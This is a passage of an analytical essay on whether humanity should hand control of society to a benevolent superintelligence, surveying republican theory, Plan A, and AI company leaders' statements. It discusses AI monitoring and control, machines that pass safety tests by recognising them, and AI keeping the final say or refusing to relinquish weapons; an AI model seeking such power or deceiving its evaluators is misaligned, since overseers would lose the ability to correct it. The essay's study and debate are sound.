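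This seems a good answer for ordinary life, though it makes freedom depend on what strangers happen to know about one another. It also strengthens Sparrow's case, because a ruling superintelligence would already exist, would know its own power and could make a plan in an instant. If it consisted of many copies, each could predict the others far better than strangers in a park can predict one another. Simpson points out in a footnote that a lone giant would not make republican freedom impossible in general, since no such giants exist, but building a superintelligence could create one.

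Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's virtue. Someone who agrees might extend this to a machine's virtue, but a single ruling machine could turn on people after one failure, whereas a village turns on one man only if several neighbours go bad at the same time, and others may still defend him. Simpson also briefly mentions that machines might one day protect people without intending to, as a lock protects a house without the householder depending on its goodwill. Automatic defences without goals of their own could make people freer by Pettit's standard, provided nobody gained control of them.

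### Standing and self-government

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the real problem with having a master is being another person's inferior. As Pettit describes his view, this can happen only between individual people, so nobody is the inferior of a river that could drown them. It also requires that the relationship affect their attitudes, for instance because the stronger welcomes the power or the weaker is grateful that the other does not use it. On this view, people could be a machine's inferiors only if it counted as a person. Even then, they could largely avoid the problem if the machine took no satisfaction in its position and the people refused to grovel. Pettit regards this as a weakness in Kolodny's view, because the stronger party would have as much power as before.

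A machine might also make people more equal. Employers dominate workers who cannot afford to leave, and husbands have dominated wives who had nowhere to go. Pettit wants the state to prevent this with laws and welfare payments, and a benevolent superintelligence could do it far more thoroughly. People would then no longer dominate one another, but they would be wholly exposed to domination by the machine. A republican who wanted to minimize domination would have to weigh these two kinds against each other, and a woman who had escaped a violent husband might reasonably prefer to live under the machine.

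Self-government would be harder to keep. Rost discusses the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued against rule by wise guardians partly because no group of people has shown the knowledge and virtue needed. A superintelligence might have both, but the philosopher David Estlund's objection that knowing best does not make anyone the boss would still apply. A doctor may know what a patient should eat but has no right to force the patient to eat it. People who value governing themselves for its own sake would lose something even if every decision improved, just as most adults would not want a wiser stranger to choose their spouse.

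*Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka's book about animal rights, offers a more hopeful model for unequal relationships. Donaldson and Kymlicka reject the view of some animal advocates that keeping pets is wrong because it makes animals dependent. Everyone depends on others in childhood, illness and old age, and they argue that dependence becomes unjust when the stronger party uses it for its own purposes or ignores what the dependant wants. They would treat domesticated animals as fellow citizens, with people who know them well interpreting their wishes. Wild animals would be sovereign communities on their own land, and animals such as city pigeons would be residents whom people mostly leave alone.

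A machine could treat humans in any of these ways. Citizenship would give them a share in a machine society's benefits and a representative to speak for them, while sovereignty would let them run their own territory. Sovereignty seems the better fit because human adults, unlike dogs, can understand a constitution and argue about it. In either case, people would have to rely on the machine to respect their status, as animals would have to rely on humans. *Zoopolis* therefore shows how a master could treat its dependants justly, but it does not show how they could compel that treatment.

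### Purpose when machines do everything better

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people would do if technology had solved all their practical problems. They would lose more than paid work. A pill could replace exercise, a machine could choose better presents than a friend can, and a robot might be a more patient parent. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy, because even many leisure activities would lose part of their point.

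He thinks a good deal would remain. People could still enjoy themselves, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as players do in a game. People still play chess and follow human tournaments although programs play far better, since the purpose is to win by one's own efforts. Some other purposes can survive because they require a particular person. Only a father can give the father's speech at his daughter's wedding, even if a machine could write a better one.

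The loss would be greatest for people whose purpose depends on being needed. A chemist who spends ten years looking for a cure wants patients to recover, and would feel differently about the work if a machine already had the cure and withheld it to spare her feelings. She could treat chemistry as a sport, but people who care about curing a disease rarely see it that way.

Most of this loss would come from the machine's abilities, since even an obedient superintelligence would make the chemist just as redundant. Being subordinate would also take away people's power to decide which work to keep for themselves. If they had the final say, they could reserve teaching or government for humans and accept somewhat worse results. Under a machine, they would need its agreement, and a machine that cared mainly about health and safety might refuse.

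### What people might get in return

A benevolent superintelligence could probably end war and poverty and cure most diseases. In 2023, nearly five million children died before their fifth birthday. Their parents might understandably prefer a machine that would have saved the children to a government they could vote out. Poverty and illness also take away freedom on either view of freedom, since a person with no money has fewer options and is easier to exploit.

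Many people would have little political freedom to give up. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute, counted 72 percent of the world's people as living in autocracies in 2024. Even in a democracy, one voter has almost no control over the government. Kolodny notes that there are few limits on what a state can do to people and that hardly anyone can avoid living under one. A kind machine would be an obvious improvement for someone who already lives under a cruel dictator.

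But dictators depend on people who may stop obeying. The sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie claimed that a despot's subjects could simply stop supporting him. Pettit rejects this because no subject can count on the others to do the same. Subjects can sometimes gain the power to withdraw their support, however. In Leipzig in October 1989, about 70,000 East Germans marched and saw how many they were, and a month later the Berlin Wall was open. Subjects of a securely established machine could not hope for anything similar. The trade might therefore be good for the people who made it but worse for their descendants, who would inherit a ruler they could never remove.

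Sparrow says the benefits would have to be spectacular to justify giving up freedom, though he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should accept the trade. This seems reasonable if freedom is one good among several. Anyone who rejects the trade whatever the benefits must hold that it is better for millions of children to die than for humanity to have a kind master, a view few people would want to defend.

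### Would it be an existential catastrophe?

Whether benevolent dependence would count as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

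Neither definition specifies who is in charge. Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life" can include machines, and Ord says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. Machine rule could therefore count as a success on both definitions if the machines and their human dependants had a magnificent future. Ord worries about a system that takes permanent control of the future, but he allows that with luck the outcome could be good.

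| Form of benevolent dependence | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|
| The machine rules kindly for a century and then hands back control | no, because it is not permanent |
| It keeps people comfortable forever but stops all further progress | yes, on both definitions, if much better futures were possible |
| It helps people and other minds to flourish on a vast scale, and keeps the final say | probably not, unless self-government is a large part of what makes a future good |

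Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation covers comfortable lives without progress, and his flawed realisation covers a civilisation that develops all the technology it can but uses it poorly. Ord would call either one an unrecoverable dystopia if it were permanent and had lost most of the value the future could have had. He includes dystopias that most people want, so people's contentment would not rule one out.

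If a machine keeps the final say but otherwise does everything well, how much people lose depends on how self-government contributes to value. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, and the machine provides everything in it except self-government. If self-government adds 10 to the total, people get 90, a serious loss but not a catastrophe. If the other goods are worth only a tenth as much to people who do not govern themselves, they get 10, and most of their potential is gone. Sparrow calls even a friendly superintelligence "disastrous for humanity", which suggests something closer to the second calculation.

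## Should humans hand over control by choice?

A handover is a deliberate human decision to give machines the final say over society. Its supporters think people might do well to give power away once they have a machine that deserves it, but they do not want a machine to seize power.

Letting a machine do a task is delegation, which becomes a handover only if people give up the ability to take the task back. A city that lets software drive its buses can return to human drivers next year. If the software could defeat any attempt to remove it, the city would have handed over its buses. A handover by choice differs from a gradual loss of control, in which nobody decides for society as a whole, and from a machine takeover, which happens without asking people. These categories can overlap. A parliament might vote for a handover because its economy could no longer run without the machines, or because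 a machine had deceived the voters.

### Government as a service

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the idea of handing over control by choice in "Against Against Handover", an essay of October 2026. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises his distinction between successionists and handoverists. Successionists want AI to succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists put human interests first, but think that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests best. Alexander finds the handoverist view plausible. Almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism, but it does have supporters. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), for example, quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who compares humans to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system.

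One can argue for handover by treating the state as a service that keeps the peace, settles disputes and pays for things people cannot easily buy for themselves. Patients would not normally insist on a worse surgeon because the better one was a machine, so perhaps citizens should not insist on a worse government. Mills (2026), in the Axios report *Scoop*, says that proponents make a similar comparison with self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all.

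Both comparisons support delegation better than handover, because a patient can change surgeons and a country can ban self-driving cars if they turn out badly. Evidence about cars is also much easier to collect than evidence about machine rule. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles. To be 95 percent confident that its cars kill fewer than one person over the same distance, a company needs about 300 million miles without a death, which a large fleet can drive fairly quickly. If human governments run a 1 percent risk of nuclear war each year, it would take about 300 years of peaceful machine rule to show with the same confidence that machines do better. Machines could still earn trust by reducing crime or running hospitals well, but success at those tasks would be weak evidence that they can prevent rare disasters.

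### Five ways to hand over

Alexander describes five arrangements, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first four names suggest political models, and the table shows who would have the final say if each arrangement followed its model.

| Arrangement | Model | Who would win a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | the Turkish army, which removed elected governments that it accused of abandoning Atatürk's principles | people on ordinary policy, the AI on the founding principles |
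| President Claude | an elected president, here named after Anthropic's AI model | people, as long as they could vote the AI out |
| Parliament of Angels | a legislature with many benevolent members | the AIs together, unless people could dismiss them |
| Night Watchman | the minimal state of libertarian theory, which only prevents force, theft and fraud | the AI on violence and theft, people on everything else |
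| God | an all-powerful and benevolent ruler | the AI |

On this reading, electing an AI president who could lose a later election would not count as handing over control, though an AI that could out-argue every opponent might never lose. Under the Kemalist model, people keep a great deal of self-government but do not know exactly where it ends. Turkish politicians could run the country for years and learn that they had crossed a line only when the army intervened.

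Teslo thinks that Alexander favours the fifth arrangement. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he writes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". They could ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Such a machine might decide to step back and let people govern themselves, but their self-government would then depend on its decision.

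### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a handover is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Ryan Greenblatt and four others. It presents Plan A, which they recommend but do not predict. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040.

Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), speaking only for himself. Under the plan, the two countries put nearly all advanced chips in data centres that each side can inspect. They let AI improve step by step, then pause its development in the mid-2030s, when it is about as capable as the greatest human minds. For about a decade, these AIs work on alignment and most other problems inside guarded buildings, where other AIs and human monitors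 watch them.

Around 2040, if people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, they hand over what Alexander calls "the sovereignty layer of government". People keep the policy layer, so the American president and the Chinese leader still make day-to-day decisions. But an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses if somebody attempts a coup and tries to launch them for no reason.

This resembles Tegmark's gatekeeper, which overrules people on one subject, but the subject here is far more important. Whoever controls the decisive weapons can also enforce a view on taxes or schools, so people would control other policies only as long as the AI let them. They would keep the final say only if the AI would return the missiles after a lawful vote, even when it thought the voters were making a terrible mistake.

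Alexander wants a handover because humans are dangerous too. Several risks limit how long people can safely wait. Governments may abandon the agreement, just as the United States and Russia let their last nuclear arms treaty lapse in 2026. One side may also hide chips. The plan estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country would need more than ten years to build a decisive AI with the rest. But training takes less computing power every year, and eventually a dangerous AI might need only the computers of a university department.

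Delaying a handover allows more research to make it safe, but also leaves more time for other catastrophes. As a simplified example, suppose that a handover today would go wrong 40 percent of the time, that each further year of research cuts this risk by a quarter, and that each year under human control carries a 1 percent risk of some other catastrophe. Handing over now would succeed 60 percent of the time. Waiting fifty years would succeed only slightly more often, because the handover would be safe by then but the world would have had a 39 percent chance of disaster first. Waiting nine years would be best, succeeding about 89 percent of the time.

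The answer changes if people can make human government safer. With a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, the best wait would be about 17 years, with a 98 percent chance of success. The calculation counts a benevolent machine ruler as a complete success. Someone who highly values self-government would wait longer, and would never hand over control if the yearly risk were low enough.

### What has to be true

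Handing over control by choice would require that the machine be benevolent, that people be able to tell, that it stay benevolent, and that people agree to its rule. Plan A mostly addresses the first two conditions.

The term "fully aligned" does not specify whose values the machine has. Alexander expects that each country might give its AIs its own values, or let companies and individuals choose, and that the AIs would then settle conflicts by economic bargaining that people could not understand. Two AIs could be perfectly aligned with their makers and still agree on a world that ordinary people in both countries disliked. Research cannot remove this problem, because people disagree about how the world should be.

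Teslo doubts that people could ever determine whether a godlike AI is benevolent. Passing tests would show very little if a bad machine could also pass them. Suppose that nine in ten candidate machines are benevolent and always pass, and that the others pass 95 percent of the time because they recognise the tests. Passing would then raise the probability that a machine is benevolent from 90 percent to about 90.5 percent.

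In the best case Alexander hopes for, researchers would replace present AI with a more mathematical kind and prove that it was aligned, or at least that it accepted correction. A proof would be much stronger evidence than tests, since a clever machine could not get around it by deceiving people. But the proof would show only that the machine meets a written specification. It would still be valid if the specification left out something that people care about, as the humanoids' instructions did in Williamson's story.

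The machine must also remain benevolent in every later version. Alexander accepts that a method good enough for AIs at the level of human genius may not be good enough for superintelligence. In the scenario, the AIs begin improving themselves rapidly soon after the handover, but he says that if they ask to wait until 2100 to be sure their successors are safe, people should let them. The AIs would therefore decide whether their successors were safe, and if they were wrong, people would already have given up the means of correcting them.

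Teslo presses hardest on consent. She asks where most of humanity would get to agree to such a regime, and what democracy would mean under it. A majority vote would not supply the consent of the minority or of people born later. Constitutions also bind people who never voted for them, but most allow amendments. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abolish it. A defender of handover could answer that children already inherit a world somebody else chose, and would rather inherit one without nuclear war.

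The circumstances of the vote matter too. Plan A relies on AI forecasters and advisers to help voters see which policies will work, and presumably the same advisers would tell them whether to trust AIs with the missiles. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the plan's slow decade as a way to keep everything reversible, but notes that only 8 percent of Americans would still have paid work by the mid-2030s. The rest would live largely on a dividend that Alexander puts at $1.6 million a person in 2035. They would be rich but, without jobs, unable to strike. A vote held before people lost that leverage would be better evidence of what they wanted.

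### What the public and researchers think

Americans do not seem to want a handover. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about the AI industry's visions of the future, and Teslo (2026) concludes in *Building an unpopular world* that they do not find these visions desirable. Koenfucius (2026), in *Rule by AI*, cites a recent poll in which a large majority said they would reject a blissful, carefree life as well-cared-for pets, with AI doing nearly all the work and making nearly all the decisions.

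The word "pets" probably put some people off, since hardly anyone likes to think of themselves as one. Elon Musk has used the same comparison, saying that people will become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives. The question also combines idleness with powerlessness, so someone who dreaded having nothing to do would give the same answer as someone who wanted to keep the vote. An AI that only prevented nuclear war and left elected governments in place might well get more support.

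Polls about the speed of AI development are easier to find. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. These answers do not show what people think of machine rule, because someone may want slower progress for fear of losing a job, and supporters of Plan A want it too.

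Nobody has published a proper count of how many AI researchers support handing control to machines. Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of this view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside the companies. Her figure is an impression from conversations, and her essay appeared three weeks after she moved to San Francisco. Some of the people she describes welcome a benevolent machine ruler, while others are only resigned to one. Later writers have repeated the number without adding evidence, sometimes as the share who "support" handover.

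One of her examples is an employee of a large AI company who told her that he did not prefer rule by AI but could see no other option once superintelligence existed. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks this attitude is typical. He told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes his explanation: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." He urged his listeners to reject the consensus. In the published lecture, *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) notes that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

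Ball's claim is about what other people privately believe, and some of them deny it. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, publicly disavowed the consensus. Still, believing that a handover is inevitable could help bring it about. If each company expects the others to give their AIs more authority regardless of what it does, holding back looks like a sacrifice that wouldn't prevent the handover.

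### What the companies have said

On 25 November 2026, Mills reported that leaders of rival companies were objecting to an idea she described as common at Anthropic, that people should let a superintelligence make some of their decisions for them. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions told her of a consensus among "some employees", so it is unclear how many hold the view. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had often advocated human control, and that Anthropic trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

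Mills also reviewed Amodei's public remarks. In a February interview, Amodei said people will want AI to take over life-and-death decisions, though society will need time to get used to it. He has also said there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. In a 2024 essay, he sketched a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps based on human values.

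Amodei replied on X the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd to suggest" that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could ever justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". According to a Chinese report on the post, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), he added that the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. He distinguished this from letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving, designing cancer drugs or writing software, with less supervision, and suggested that AI self-improvement might need limits. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

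Most of those remarks are consistent with the denial. Turning over a life-critical decision is delegation as long as people can take it back, and a hospital could stop using an AI that diagnosed badly. The economy Amodei described in 2024 comes closer to a handover, because people who live on what machines award them might find it hard to overrule the machines. But he offered it as one possibility and did not recommend it.

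Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, but gives more weight to explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Parekh mentions one of these leaders, co-founder Tom Brown, who said in 2025 that he expected a "handoff". Brown could expect a handoff without wanting one, and a colleague's opinion is better evidence about the company than about Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, disagrees with Williams and finds the denial consistent with everything he knows Amodei has said publicly. The closest he found to a counterexample was a 2023 Anthropic slide, and he doubts that it had full corporate approval.

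Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the New York Times on 18 November that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea", and that AI could also gain control by accident, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). On 30 November he and Greg Brockman, the company's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It says that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and treats this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

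In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) describes the statement's two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes compared with people. The second is that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. Downes calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is somewhat harsh, because a safeguard requirement could stop a company that failed to meet it. But an evolving limit constrains a company only if somebody outside the company decides when it changes.

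Other executives have taken similar positions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Amodei dismissed his rivals' statements as slogans, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Amodei complained that his rivals sell much the same products as Anthropic, with the same trend towards more automation. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to Anthropic. The leaders of all these companies reject a handover in public while they build the systems that would make one possible, so their statements are a poor guide to what will happen.

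### Is there a stable alternative?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, does not like handover either, but he tells its opponents that every alternative he knows of is worse or would soon collapse, except not building superintelligence. He thinks most AI leaders know that people do not want a handover, and talk about democracy in the hope that somebody will work out the details later.

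His worry about stability is understandable, because countries that kept superintelligent machines under human supervision would all have to resist indefinitely the same competitive pressure that drives gradual disempowerment. Mowshowitz quotes a related observation by an OpenAI employee who posts as roon, that organisations of every kind end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever they originally wanted.

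A limit on capability would address the cause of the problem, but a limit strict enough to keep people in charge would amount to a decision not to build superintelligence for as long as it lasted. It is therefore a version of Mowshowitz's exception, not an answer to him. A limit would also need enforcement, which might involve, as in Plan A, inspectors in data centres and two rival governments that raise the limit together. A handover by agreement needs the same enforcement, since somebody has to hold the race back until the machines are trustworthy. The difficulty of enforcing a limit is therefore no reason to prefer Plan A's handover to continued human control, at least in the first decade or two.

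Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, would use AI to keep people in control. Aligned AIs would monitor other AIs on people's behalf and stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep those too weak to endanger the world. He thinks this will fail on the present path. It needs a cap on the pace of progress, and Mowshowitz reports that Barak does not know a good way to set one. An early lead would not be enough if the misaligned AIs grew faster. If the aligned AIs started with twice the resources and grew by 10 percent a month, while the misaligned ones grew by 12 percent, the lead would be gone in a little over three years.

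Parekh would rather see billions of AIs working for eight billion people than one or two in charge. This would make it harder for any single machine to take over, but people would also have many more machines to supervise.

Governments could also try machine rule for a limited period and keep a way to reverse it. The Romans gave a dictator sweeping powers in an emergency, usually for no more than six months. The limit held for centuries, but Sulla took the office without one in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar later had himself made dictator for life. A modern trial might let an AI run one province's courts or water supply for a fixed five years, with enough trained people to take over again. The trial would expose incompetence and honest mistakes, but it would be much less likely to expose a machine that behaved well because it was still on trial.

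A successful trial would also raise the question of why anyone should go further. If a machine governs well while people can remove it, they appear to gain nothing by making it irremovable. Plan A makes a serious argument that a guardian people can remove at will does not protect them from the most dangerous people. For example, a president planning a coup would first switch off the AI guarding the missiles.

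But people could keep the power to remove a machine without giving that power to any one president. Removal could require large majorities in most countries, in two votes held a year apart. That would stop a sudden coup and still leave the final decision with people, much as many constitutions protect courts from the government of the day but can still be amended. It would work only if the machine gave up the missiles when people voted to remove it, even if it was sure that they were wrong.
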